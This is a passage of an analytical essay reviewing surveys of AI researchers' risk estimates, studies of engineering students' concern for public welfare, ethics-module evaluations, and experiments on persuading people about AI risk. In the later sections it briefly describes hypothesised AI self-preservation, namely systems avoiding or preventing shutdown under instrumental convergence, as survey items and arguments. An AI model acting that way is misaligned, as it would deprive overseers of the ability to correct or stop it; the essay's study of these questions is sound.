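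Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected sharper objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and he argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

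Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She says funding for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please funders. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%, so a surplus of people already worried about AI can't explain the result.

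This convincingly answers the charge that the wrong people responded, but it makes the 5% figure harder to interpret. The survey's example for the lowest level of previous thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have hardly considered the subject also say 5%, the figure may be what a sensible person writes down when asked about something unlikely but not impossible. It would then be weak evidence of a belief that guides anyone's work. Dietterich's complaint explains less, because the three extinction questions in the table above don't require respondents to assume anything about future machines.

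### The case for "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the phrase "normal technology" from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A normal technology can still be powerful and dangerous, like electricity. On this view, the harm comes mainly from how people deploy AI, and societies can manage it with regulation, liability and professional standards, much as they have other technologies.

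Researchers tend to talk about AI this way when they use their own words. Nearly a quarter of the UCL answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The AI Impacts data also offer some support for this view. In that survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research.

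Researchers who see AI as a normal technology can still support restraint. Two-thirds of the UCL sample agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Support for requiring explicit permission from whoever made the material was nearly as high in industry (43%) as in universities (47%). A newcomer could therefore learn to be cautious about data, accountability and use from colleagues who never mention extinction.

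Three other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise give a similar picture of a field that is enthusiastic but wants some limits:

- Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) questioned 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Among the public the figure was 21.2%. Scientists were also much more likely to be simply positive (20.6% against 4.4%).
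- In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.
- Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. They were more optimistic than the American public but shared its wish for more regulation.

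Ambivalence may be the most useful of the three descriptions. A person who expects both great benefits and great risks can rank misinformation as the top concern and still give extinction a 5% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes.

Another UCL result is harder to reconcile with the "normal technology" reading. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, but most meanings of the term describe something quite unlike earlier technologies. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Since only 5% named existential risk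 or alignment, most of those who wanted rapid development must have had a different main worry.

No poll can settle whether AI actually is a normal technology, and the UCL team ran this one before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew noted, so its results are getting old.

### Junior and senior researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, and whether respondents attributed public mistrust to ignorance, but not by career stage. Their account of the Bao, AAAI and Pew surveys doesn't include a comparison by career stage either.

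Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that surveys like AI Impacts' probably attract junior people, who get less email and are more eager to be heard. She seems to have been right about who replies, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees overall.

This affects the results only if senior researchers think differently. An appendix to the AI Impacts paper reports, by group, the share of participants who put at least a 5% chance on "extremely bad" outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything. Among all participants, it was 57.8%.

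| Measure of seniority | Broadest group | Narrower group | Most senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62.3% (100 or more) | 59.0% (1,000 or more) | 56.3% (10,000 or more) |
| Start of PhD | 58.8% (by 2018) | 58.5% (by 2013) | 54.7% (by 2003) |
| Time in current field | 54.4% (5 years or more) | 51.4% (10 years or more) | 48.0% (20 years or more) |

The paper concludes that seniority had little effect. That is broadly fair, although the share falls a little along every row. The groups also overlap, since the five-year group includes everyone with 20 years in the field, so differences look smaller than they are.

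None of the groups consists of newcomers, but their figure can be roughly estimated. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half of the sample is in the "5 years or more" group. If the figure is 54.4% for that half and 57.8% for the whole sample, it should be about 61% for the newer half. That would be about seven points higher than for researchers with five years or more, and 13 points higher than for those with 20 years or more.

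The citation figures suggest the opposite for less-cited researchers, since those with 100 or more citations were above the overall figure. Chance could explain much of these differences, but that is hard to judge because the appendix gives no group sizes. When AI Impacts checked for bias, it looked up citations and PhD dates for only 369 respondents. If the table relies on the same people, and 60 of them had started a PhD by 2003, the margin of error on that group's 54.7% would be about 13 points either way.

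The best available evidence is compatible with no difference, or with newcomers being slightly more worried than veterans. It rules out the idea that mainly the young are alarmed, because even among people with 20 years in the field, nearly half gave at least 5%. The shortage of senior respondents probably didn't inflate the headline figure either, since those with 1,000 or more citations were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than the whole sample.

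Even a firm difference between junior and senior researchers would not show that experience makes people less worried, since age, cohort and selection could each produce the pattern in the bottom row.

AI Impacts asked about the best pace of progress, which bears on restraint, but the paper doesn't compare junior and senior researchers' answers to that question. The team has posted its anonymised data online, so somebody may be able to make the comparison without a new survey.

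The surveys provide more evidence about employers. The UCL team expected researchers in companies and universities to differ because they face different incentives. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But Karanam reports that about the same proportion named existential risk in both sectors, and AI Impacts found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both. "Industry" covers far more than the frontier AI companies, so these averages could hide strong effects at a few of them.

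### What has changed since

The earlier AI Impacts surveys suggest that dramatic news does not necessarily alarm researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent scientists signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but only to 70% in 2023. Each round surveyed a fresh sample, so some individuals may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out.

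The events of 2026 may have had more effect. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Both large surveys had ended long before then. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for 241 AI models.

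One new survey suggests that support for slowing AI may be growing among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The questions differ, though, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher could want the most advanced models delayed while hoping for faster progress in the rest of the field.

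## Does technical education weaken or strengthen concern for the public?

Several American teams have questioned the same engineering students near the start and end of college, so their studies can show changes in attitude over a degree, which surveys of working researchers can't. The studies asked how much engineers should care about what technology does to the public, though none focused on AI. Engineering's codes of ethics make this concern the profession's first duty, and few professions have come closer to writing down a norm of restraint. One code tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public" and to notify the proper authority if someone overrules them when the public is in danger.

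### What happened to Cech's students

The best-known of these studies, by the sociologist Erin Cech, followed students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. The students answered a survey each spring and another 18 months after graduation, according to Rice University's *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013). Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* uses data on 326 students, more than half of them from MIT.

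For three of the four measures, students rated how important certain things are to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, which Cech calls social consciousness, averages four answers about what matters to the student personally: improving society, being active in the community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

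All four fell significantly between the first year and the third or fourth. An earlier analysis by Cech, limited to 245 students who stayed in engineering, gives the averages:

| Measure | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Consequences of technology (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| How people use machines (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
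| Social consciousness (1 to 4) | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview published by the National Society of Professional Engineers, Cech said she had expected concern to stay flat and was surprised by how much it fell.

Every average was still on the "important" side of its scale, so the students hadn't become indifferent. The largest fall was on the question least connected to ethics. A student who specialises in chemical processes may sensibly decide that a good career there doesn't depend on knowing how people use machines. Asking what makes a career successful invites a factual answer, and a student could care about the public as much as ever and still learn from an internship that employers don't promote people for it. The social consciousness questions are better here because they ask about the student's own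 values, and scores on them also fell slightly.

Concern for the public didn't recover after graduation among students who went on to engineering jobs. Cech said on Sketch Model (2022), an audio series about engineering education, that it stayed about the same. After 18 months, there was no sign that students had put social questions aside to learn the mathematics and then returned to them once they were designing things for real customers. The comparison leaves out graduates who took other kinds of work.

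### How students might learn to set social questions aside

Cech doesn't blame cold-hearted teachers. On her account, students pick up a series of small cues about what counts as "real" engineering:

1. The curriculum has a core and a periphery. Students need certain grades in the core technical courses to continue, while courses about society are often electives or belong to other departments.
2. Homework and exams follow the same division. A typical problem about water pressure gives the dimensions of some pipes and asks for a number. It doesn't ask why the pressure is low, or whether somebody richer has been taking the water.
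3. Instructors add cues of their own, for example by introducing a module on technical writing as something they have to teach.
4. Students then police one another, with jokes and criticism for anyone who strays off the subject. When Cech raised questions about inequality as an undergraduate, her teachers and classmates didn't see them as relevant.
5. Eventually, leaving such questions out seems to be part of doing objective work.

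Cech describes three beliefs that support this culture. "Depoliticisation" is the belief that engineers can and should keep politics and culture out of technical work. The "technical/social dualism" is the belief that technical and social skills are separate and that the technical ones are more valuable. The "meritocratic ideology" is the belief that people succeed or fail through their own talent and effort, which makes problems such as poverty seem outside an engineer's responsibility. *Depoliticization and the Structure of Engineering Education* adds that engineers seem to engage with the social consequences of their work only during controversies.

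This explanation is plausible, and it would easily extend to a machine learning course in which every assignment is graded on test-set accuracy. The evidence for the mechanism comes from another part of the survey, because none of the four measures covers depoliticisation, dualism or meritocracy. In that part, students rated how important various things were to their engineering programme, from 1 (very unimportant) to 4 (very important). Among the 245 students analysed, ethical and social issues averaged 2.81 in the first year, compared with 3.46 for innovation and 3.73 for foundations in mathematics and science.

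First-year students who rated the programme's emphasis on ethical and social issues a point higher than others did later tended to rate understanding the consequences of technology about 0.35 points higher, and professional and ethical responsibilities about 0.26 points higher. Emphasis on policy, general education and writing had mostly weaker links with concern for the public.

In the earlier paper, Cech says the lack of emphasis is "causally related" to the decline. The data don't support a claim that strong. Her statistical models held the college constant, so they mainly compared students at the same college who had rated its emphasis differently. Some of those students were in different branches of engineering, but many must have taken the same courses. A student who already cared about ethics may simply have noticed more of it.

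One of Cech's own results suggests that students' ratings of their programme depend partly on their own values. Students who came to see less ethical emphasis in their programme between the first and third years ended up with higher social consciousness than average. Cech suggests that they had recognised what was missing and were resisting it. They may also have judged the programme more harshly because they cared more.

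The link also held for only some measures. First-year emphasis predicted changes in social consciousness and in the importance students gave to understanding technology's consequences, but not in the importance they gave to knowing how people use machines, which fell the most. The models for the combined scales explained only about 4% to 6% of the differences in how much students changed.

Comparing the colleges gives a rough test that depends less on individual perceptions. Olin and Smith had new programmes that tried to emphasise ethics explicitly, so their students should have kept more of their concern. After adjusting for first-year answers, Cech compared each of the other colleges with MIT on all four measures. The only statistically significant difference in the twelve comparisons was that Smith students attached more importance to professional and ethical responsibilities. The culture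 of engineering may be too strong for one college to resist, or the programme may have less effect than Cech thinks.

### Did the degree cause the decline?

Cech's study followed only engineering students, so we can't tell from it whether engineering education caused the decline in concern for the public. Students in every field change between 18 and 22, as they find partners, take on debt and start to think about salaries. Students of history or biology may also have become less concerned over the same years.

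Comparisons between fields don't settle whether technical education weakens or strengthens concern for the public. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) cites a study from 2000 in which engineering students had, on average, lower commitments to social action than students in other disciplines. That gap could have existed before the students started college, as it did for the economics students at Amherst.

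Cech compared the same 245 students' earlier and later answers, so dropout can't explain why their concern for the public fell. Dropout could still widen the gap in concern between the entering and graduating classes, though. Cech said on Sketch Model that first-year students with strong commitments to public welfare were more likely to leave engineering.

Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, tested this at a large public university. She counted students as highly concerned if their answers to nine questions on social responsibility put them in about the top quarter of their year, then checked who was still studying engineering in September 2016 (January 2017 for the last group):

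| Year of entry | Highly concerned students who left | Other students who left |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 45% of 33 | 28% of 89 |
| 2012 | 44% of 16 | 34% of 41 |
| 2014 | 39% of 44 | 34% of 113 |
| 2015 | 23% of 35 | 28% of 90 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. With the years combined, about 37% of the highly concerned students left, compared with 31% of the others, and that gap could still easily be chance. Even if it is real, it would hardly change the student body, since highly concerned students made up 28% of those who entered and 26% of those who stayed. The later groups had been at university for two years or less, so more of them may have left since. Bielefeldt also counted a move into computer science as leaving engineering, which matters when applying her figures to AI.

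An earlier interview study that Bielefeldt describes found a much larger gap. Seven of the ten students who had chosen engineering largely to help disadvantaged people left, compared with four of the 24 others. But only one of the nine leavers the researchers interviewed gave a frustrated ambition to help people as a primary reason. Others also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive teachers or a disappointing internship.

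The decline Cech found may have more to do with when she surveyed students than with dropout. Howland and colleagues surveyed engineering and technology students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and rebuilt Cech's social consciousness scale from four very similar questions. Scores among Cech's students had fallen from 2.94 to 2.74, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scores among the newer students barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95.

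The question about racial understanding may help explain why the two studies' results differ. The importance Cech's students gave this value fell by 0.39 points, more than 40% of the total fall across the four personal values. In Howland and colleagues' later study, it rose. They note that their survey period included the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race. If events can raise a value during an engineering degree, other events, or a lack of them, might help explain the fall a decade earlier. But the studies also used different colleges, so the difference may not be due to timing.

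Howland and colleagues replicated Cech's study only in part, leaving out the three career questions, two of which had shown the largest falls. Their other results were mostly reassuring. By the final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that risky uses of new technologies are entirely the users' responsibility. Scores on a scale of moral disengagement, which measures how readily people excuse bad conduct, barely changed. But in all three surveys, students ranked social considerations last out of seven and health and safety first.

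Howland and colleagues conclude that ethics education is having a positive effect, but their data can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, they had no comparison group. Cech's causal claim goes too far for the same reason.

*Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found something in between. The study surveyed Georgia Tech students just before they started in 2017 and again in spring 2021. Of the 845 who completed the first survey, 124 were in the final sample, and 41% of those were not studying engineering. Two of the three main measures stayed flat. The third, "professional connectedness", is roughly a sense that one should use one's professional skills to help others. It fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is similar to the fall in Cech's social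 consciousness scale. However, by the second survey the students had also lived through a year of the pandemic.

Schiff and colleagues also gave students ten imaginary stones to divide among eight priorities for their future careers. By the end of college, salary had gained 0.39 stones on average, while helping others had gained 0.15, an increase that could be due to chance. The students had come to care more about money, perhaps without caring less about other people, but either change could make them less willing to turn down a job.

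The interviews show how concern can grow while mattering less in practice. Of 19 students the team interviewed twice, 13 became more socially responsible in some respect, but for ten of them the change was minor, mostly greater awareness. Their confidence that they could do anything about the problems tended to fall, in some cases because of internships. A computer science student described being "a lot more cynical nowadays" about the technology industry and expected to do socially useful work only in side projects. In the formula for restraint given earlier, this student's estimate of the harm may have risen while Δ*p*, the difference one person's choices could make, shrank.

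A flat average can also hide considerable change among individual students. Bielefeldt, in *Engineering Students' Varied and Changing Views of Social Responsibility*, mentions a large earlier study in which 43% of students changed significantly in their attitudes to social responsibility. If about as many students became more concerned as became less concerned, the average would barely change.

These panels don't establish that engineering degrees generally weaken concern for the public. They offer even less evidence that the degrees strengthen it, since none found a broad increase.

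*Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan for a closer replication at five California State University campuses, with annual surveys from autumn 2025, but contains no results. Wilson and Bowen intended to reuse Cech's questions, including those on careers, with a very different population. Half of the system's undergraduates receive Pell grants, federal grants for students from poorer families, whereas the average family income in Cech's sample was about $99,000.

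The California survey also includes open questions about military contractors. Long Beach has representatives of such companies on its engineering dean's advisory council, while San Francisco State has no public ties to them, so comparing the campuses might show whether an industry's presence affects what students think engineers are responsible for. However, the plan has no comparison group from other subjects. The survey also gives students a summary of their own college's links with contractors, which could change their views if the same people read it every year.

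### What ethics modules change

Cech warns that adding a separate ethics course to reverse the decline can backfire, because students may conclude that ethics isn't part of their other courses. She would rather put ethical questions into the most technical classes and grade the answers. Even then, she doubts that occasional modules are enough. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014)*, quotes her as saying that "subtle messages" about the value of social questions may undo the effect.

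Students can take courses that cover ethics without noticing any effect on their views. Bielefeldt and Canney (2014), in *Social Responsibility Attitudes of First-Year Engineering Students and the Impact of Courses*, asked students which courses had influenced their views of social responsibility. At one institution, 35% said none had, although the required first-year courses covered ethics and the social impacts of engineering. At Georgia Tech, only 20% of students said they dealt with social responsibility at least monthly within their major, compared with 68% who did so through their own reading and viewing.

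Several computer science departments have tried teaching ethics within technical courses. Harvard's pilot programme gave students a short survey after each ethics session. According to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), more than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting, and in all but two classes more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in future computer science courses. That is a good result for a compulsory class, but the surveys measured satisfaction rather than whether the sessions changed the students.

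A team at the University of Toronto ran a better test in early 2021. It added two modules on contact tracing during the pandemic to a programming course for students who planned to major in computer science. Students argued for the viewpoint of an assigned person, such as a health professional or someone for whom privacy was paramount. A similar course without the modules served as the comparison. At the start and end, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a reader's summary of the study, gives the results:

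| | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| Without modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The students who took the modules gained about 3.9 points more than the comparison group. That is nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, a large effect for two modules. By the end, the average student who took the modules scored higher than roughly 73% of the comparison group.

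The Toronto gains don't show that two modules more than make up for four years of disengagement, because that study and Cech's, which found a decline of a quarter of a standard deviation, measured different things. A student can become more interested in ethics and more confident about discussing it without attaching more importance to public welfare. The Toronto students also rated themselves about a week after ethics classes whose purpose was obvious, so some may have given the answers they thought the teachers wanted.

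The groups weren't randomly assigned, and they differed in some ways. For example, women made up 24% of the module group and 38% of the comparison group. This is less worrying because the two groups had nearly identical scores at the start, but one class may still have had a livelier teacher or more responsive students.

The Toronto team didn't aim to change students' values. One of its principles was "Don't proselytize", and it wanted to teach students how to think about ethics without telling them what to conclude. That policy is defensible for a university, but it means a module could succeed without changing students' willingness to hold back from harmful work. The writing exercise that went with the modules counted for 1% of the course grade, and on Cech's theory students would infer from this how little ethics matters.

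Later Toronto studies examined whether the effects last. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarizes a 2023 study of students who had taken ethics modules in several courses. A modest number of modules, spread over the degree, seemed to be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence, and adding more did not necessarily help. A 2024 study examined whether students learned more about ethics on their own and whether the modules had helped them with ethical problems on work placements. The results suggested that modules can have these effects, although the team says the questions need further study.

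Other colleges have reported gains. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) found positive results at Northeastern University but acknowledged that the popularity of such modules "has outpaced the evidence" for them.

### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Ethics teaching could improve what students know, how well they reason, what they value or what they do, but improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. Howland and colleagues review evaluations that used the Defining Issues Test, a standard measure of moral reasoning. In one, scores rose modestly after students worked through a video about an engineering dilemma. In another, neither a semester-long ethics course nor a module inside an engineering course produced a significant improvement. In a third, a graduate class took two tests and improved on only one.

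Students' conduct can get worse while their moral reasoning improves. Howland and colleagues describe a project that surveyed 3,914 engineering students at 18 American institutions and surveyed 450 of them again two years later. Those students' moral reasoning had improved and they did more voluntary work, but their knowledge of engineering ethics had not meaningfully improved and they had become more likely to cheat. The project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have changed without the teaching they received. Still, a course could raise students' scores on a reasoning test without making them more honest.

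Some of the knowledge questions in Howland and colleagues' survey are about restraint. In one, an engineer, Jean, finds that a client's planned factory could contaminate the local water more severely than previously estimated, and the client tells her not to mention it at a public hearing. The correct answer is that she should end her contract. Students averaged 5.57 correct answers out of eight in their first year and 5.91 in their last, so they started fairly well and improved a little. But a student loses nothing by answering the question about Jean correctly, while a real engineer in her position would lose the client by acting on that answer.

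### Testing a course on AI safety

None of these evaluations covered a course on catastrophic risk from AI, and their results may not apply to one. The Toronto modules dealt with a trade-off between privacy and public health, on which students could accept the same facts and still disagree about values. On AI risk, the facts are also in dispute. If students finish a course with higher estimates of the chance of extinction, its supporters might say the students understood the arguments, while its critics might say they absorbed the teacher's opinions. A course that teaches the subject well could also lower the estimates of students who arrived with an unexamined figure of 50%.

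Because students choose their courses, a course's effect on them is hard to isolate, as it was for Harvard's AI classes. A popular course could avoid this problem by allocating its places by lottery. Researchers could then survey the students who got in and those who didn't, before the course, at its end and two years later.

An evaluation with 30 students in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the effect at Toronto. Detecting an effect the size of Cech's decline would take about 250 students in each group, so several universities would have to pool their classes.

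The choice of questions would matter as much as the sample size. Besides asking for a probability, the researchers could ask students to rank AI against other problems and to say how much salary they would give up to avoid a project they considered dangerous. Two years later, they could ask the graduates which jobs they had been offered and which they had turned down.

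## Do arguments, student groups and supervisors change newcomers' minds?

Newcomers to AI also come across arguments about catastrophic risk outside their courses, in articles, at talks and over lunch. Several researchers have measured people's beliefs before and after they encountered such arguments. The changes were mostly small, though in one study people new to the subject changed their views much more than the rest. Student groups seem to work differently, by attracting people who are already interested in AI risk and helping them make a career of it, which can matter a lot even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

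### Is scepticism a gap in knowledge?

Severin Field suspects that many AI experts are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had graduate training or at least a year's work in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with eight terms, four of them from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

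The same people rated nine statements about AI. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want the people building the technology to watch for it.

People who knew the safety terms least also tended to worry least. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The link looked stronger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

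Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. But the causation could easily run the other way. A researcher who finds the danger plausible will read about it and learn the terms, while one who decided long ago that machines can't have goals of their own has no reason to. People can also hold the belief without knowing the terms. In the sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

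The sample makes the correlation even harder to interpret. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with about 100 PhD students. About 10% responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. Field also invited safety researchers from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers know the terms and are worried, so including them produces a correlation even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else.

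Only about eight people were safety researchers, but the groups they were counted in were also small. Roughly 26 people knew scalable oversight, and about four of them trusted the off switch. The safety researchers' average answer on the off-switch statement was 1.29 out of 5, so hardly any of them can have agreed with it. If seven of the 26 were safety researchers, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%. The gap between people who knew the term and people who didn't then shrinks from 26 percentage points to 20, which could be chance in a group that size.

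Other evidence also suggests that the link is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the Harvard talk on existential risk in March 2026, attendees who had read a great deal about the subject gave risk estimates no higher than those who had read a little. That audience was also self-selected, but the result is what one would expect if knowing the arguments and believing them were largely separate.

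Field also asked when people should build AGI, which measures attitudes toward restraint more directly than a question about worry does. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to trust that it could be switched off (3.4 out of 5 on average), while those who never wanted it did not (1.8). Preferences about pace evidently go together with beliefs about control, though a person might form either one first.

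### A short reading or a long conversation

The survey included a small experiment. Field's software assigned each participant at random to one of four short texts, and participants rated the nine statements before and after reading:

- Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why machines might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies
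- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED news story about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, included as a baseline

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant. People reacted much the same way to all four texts, though they found Russell's the most convincing. In their comments, several objected to arguments that extend a trend line into the future, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

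Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. This is possible, but the experiment was unlikely to find a change in views anyway. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the ethics modules at Toronto. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is too little time for most people to revise their view of their own profession.

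In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, 38 of them PhD students, for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point. At least 18 therefore did both, which suggests that many had no settled opinion before the interview.

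Gates wrote to 86 of the AI researchers interviewed five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, there was no comparison group, and the researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them. The question about beliefs was also yes-or-no, so someone who had become more sceptical could have answered yes. The interviews and the follow-up both took place before ChatGPT was released, when an AI researcher was more likely never to have thought about AGI.

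The interviews also suggest why a persuaded researcher might carry on as before. Many supposed that governments or AI companies had the problem under control, or would by the time it mattered. Others had different research priorities, or doubted they were well placed to help. Those open to working on alignment mostly wanted a specific problem close to their existing work, so a newcomer may accept an argument but not act on it because nobody has shown them what they could do. In a follow-up pilot study, 28 researchers read or watched introductions to AI risk and preferred technical ones by machine learning researchers to philosophical ones.

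People can also keep disagreeing after a great deal of argument. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. It found large disagreements between the two groups over AI. Some of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A young engineer who holds that view might accept nearly every step of the argument for AI risk and still see no reason to hold back during a 40-year career.

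### Newcomers move most

The Harvard event allows a comparison between newcomers and people who knew the subject. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. He then spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and another 13 on questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended heavily on how much they already knew:

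| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense because people who know a subject well have already heard most of what a speaker will say. The "experts" who became less worried were only two people, so that row is weak evidence.

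The talk may have changed opinions less than the survey results suggest. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and everyone in the room knew which answer he would have liked. Nobody surveyed a similar group that hadn't heard the talk. Forty of the 129 people who filled in the first survey didn't fill in the second, and those the talk didn't impress may have been more likely to leave early.

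Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates more also tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. But people could equally have become much surer about humanity's future because they had heard mostly one side during an hour with one speaker.

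A poll of the American public suggests that such shifts might be fragile. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed roughly 570 people in four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar, saw an argument for the danger, and then gave a new estimate. In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, 20% of the 500 people in the main round raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points.

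Even that small rise should be treated with caution, because much of the movement in estimates was probably noise. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and respondents rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to making music, the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument from expert opinion, that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, did worst at raising estimates. Respondents had started with an average of 24%, so some may have found the experts' figure reassuring. Campaigners often quote the researchers' median of 5% as a warning, but it could also reassure students like those at Mines, who gave much higher estimates.

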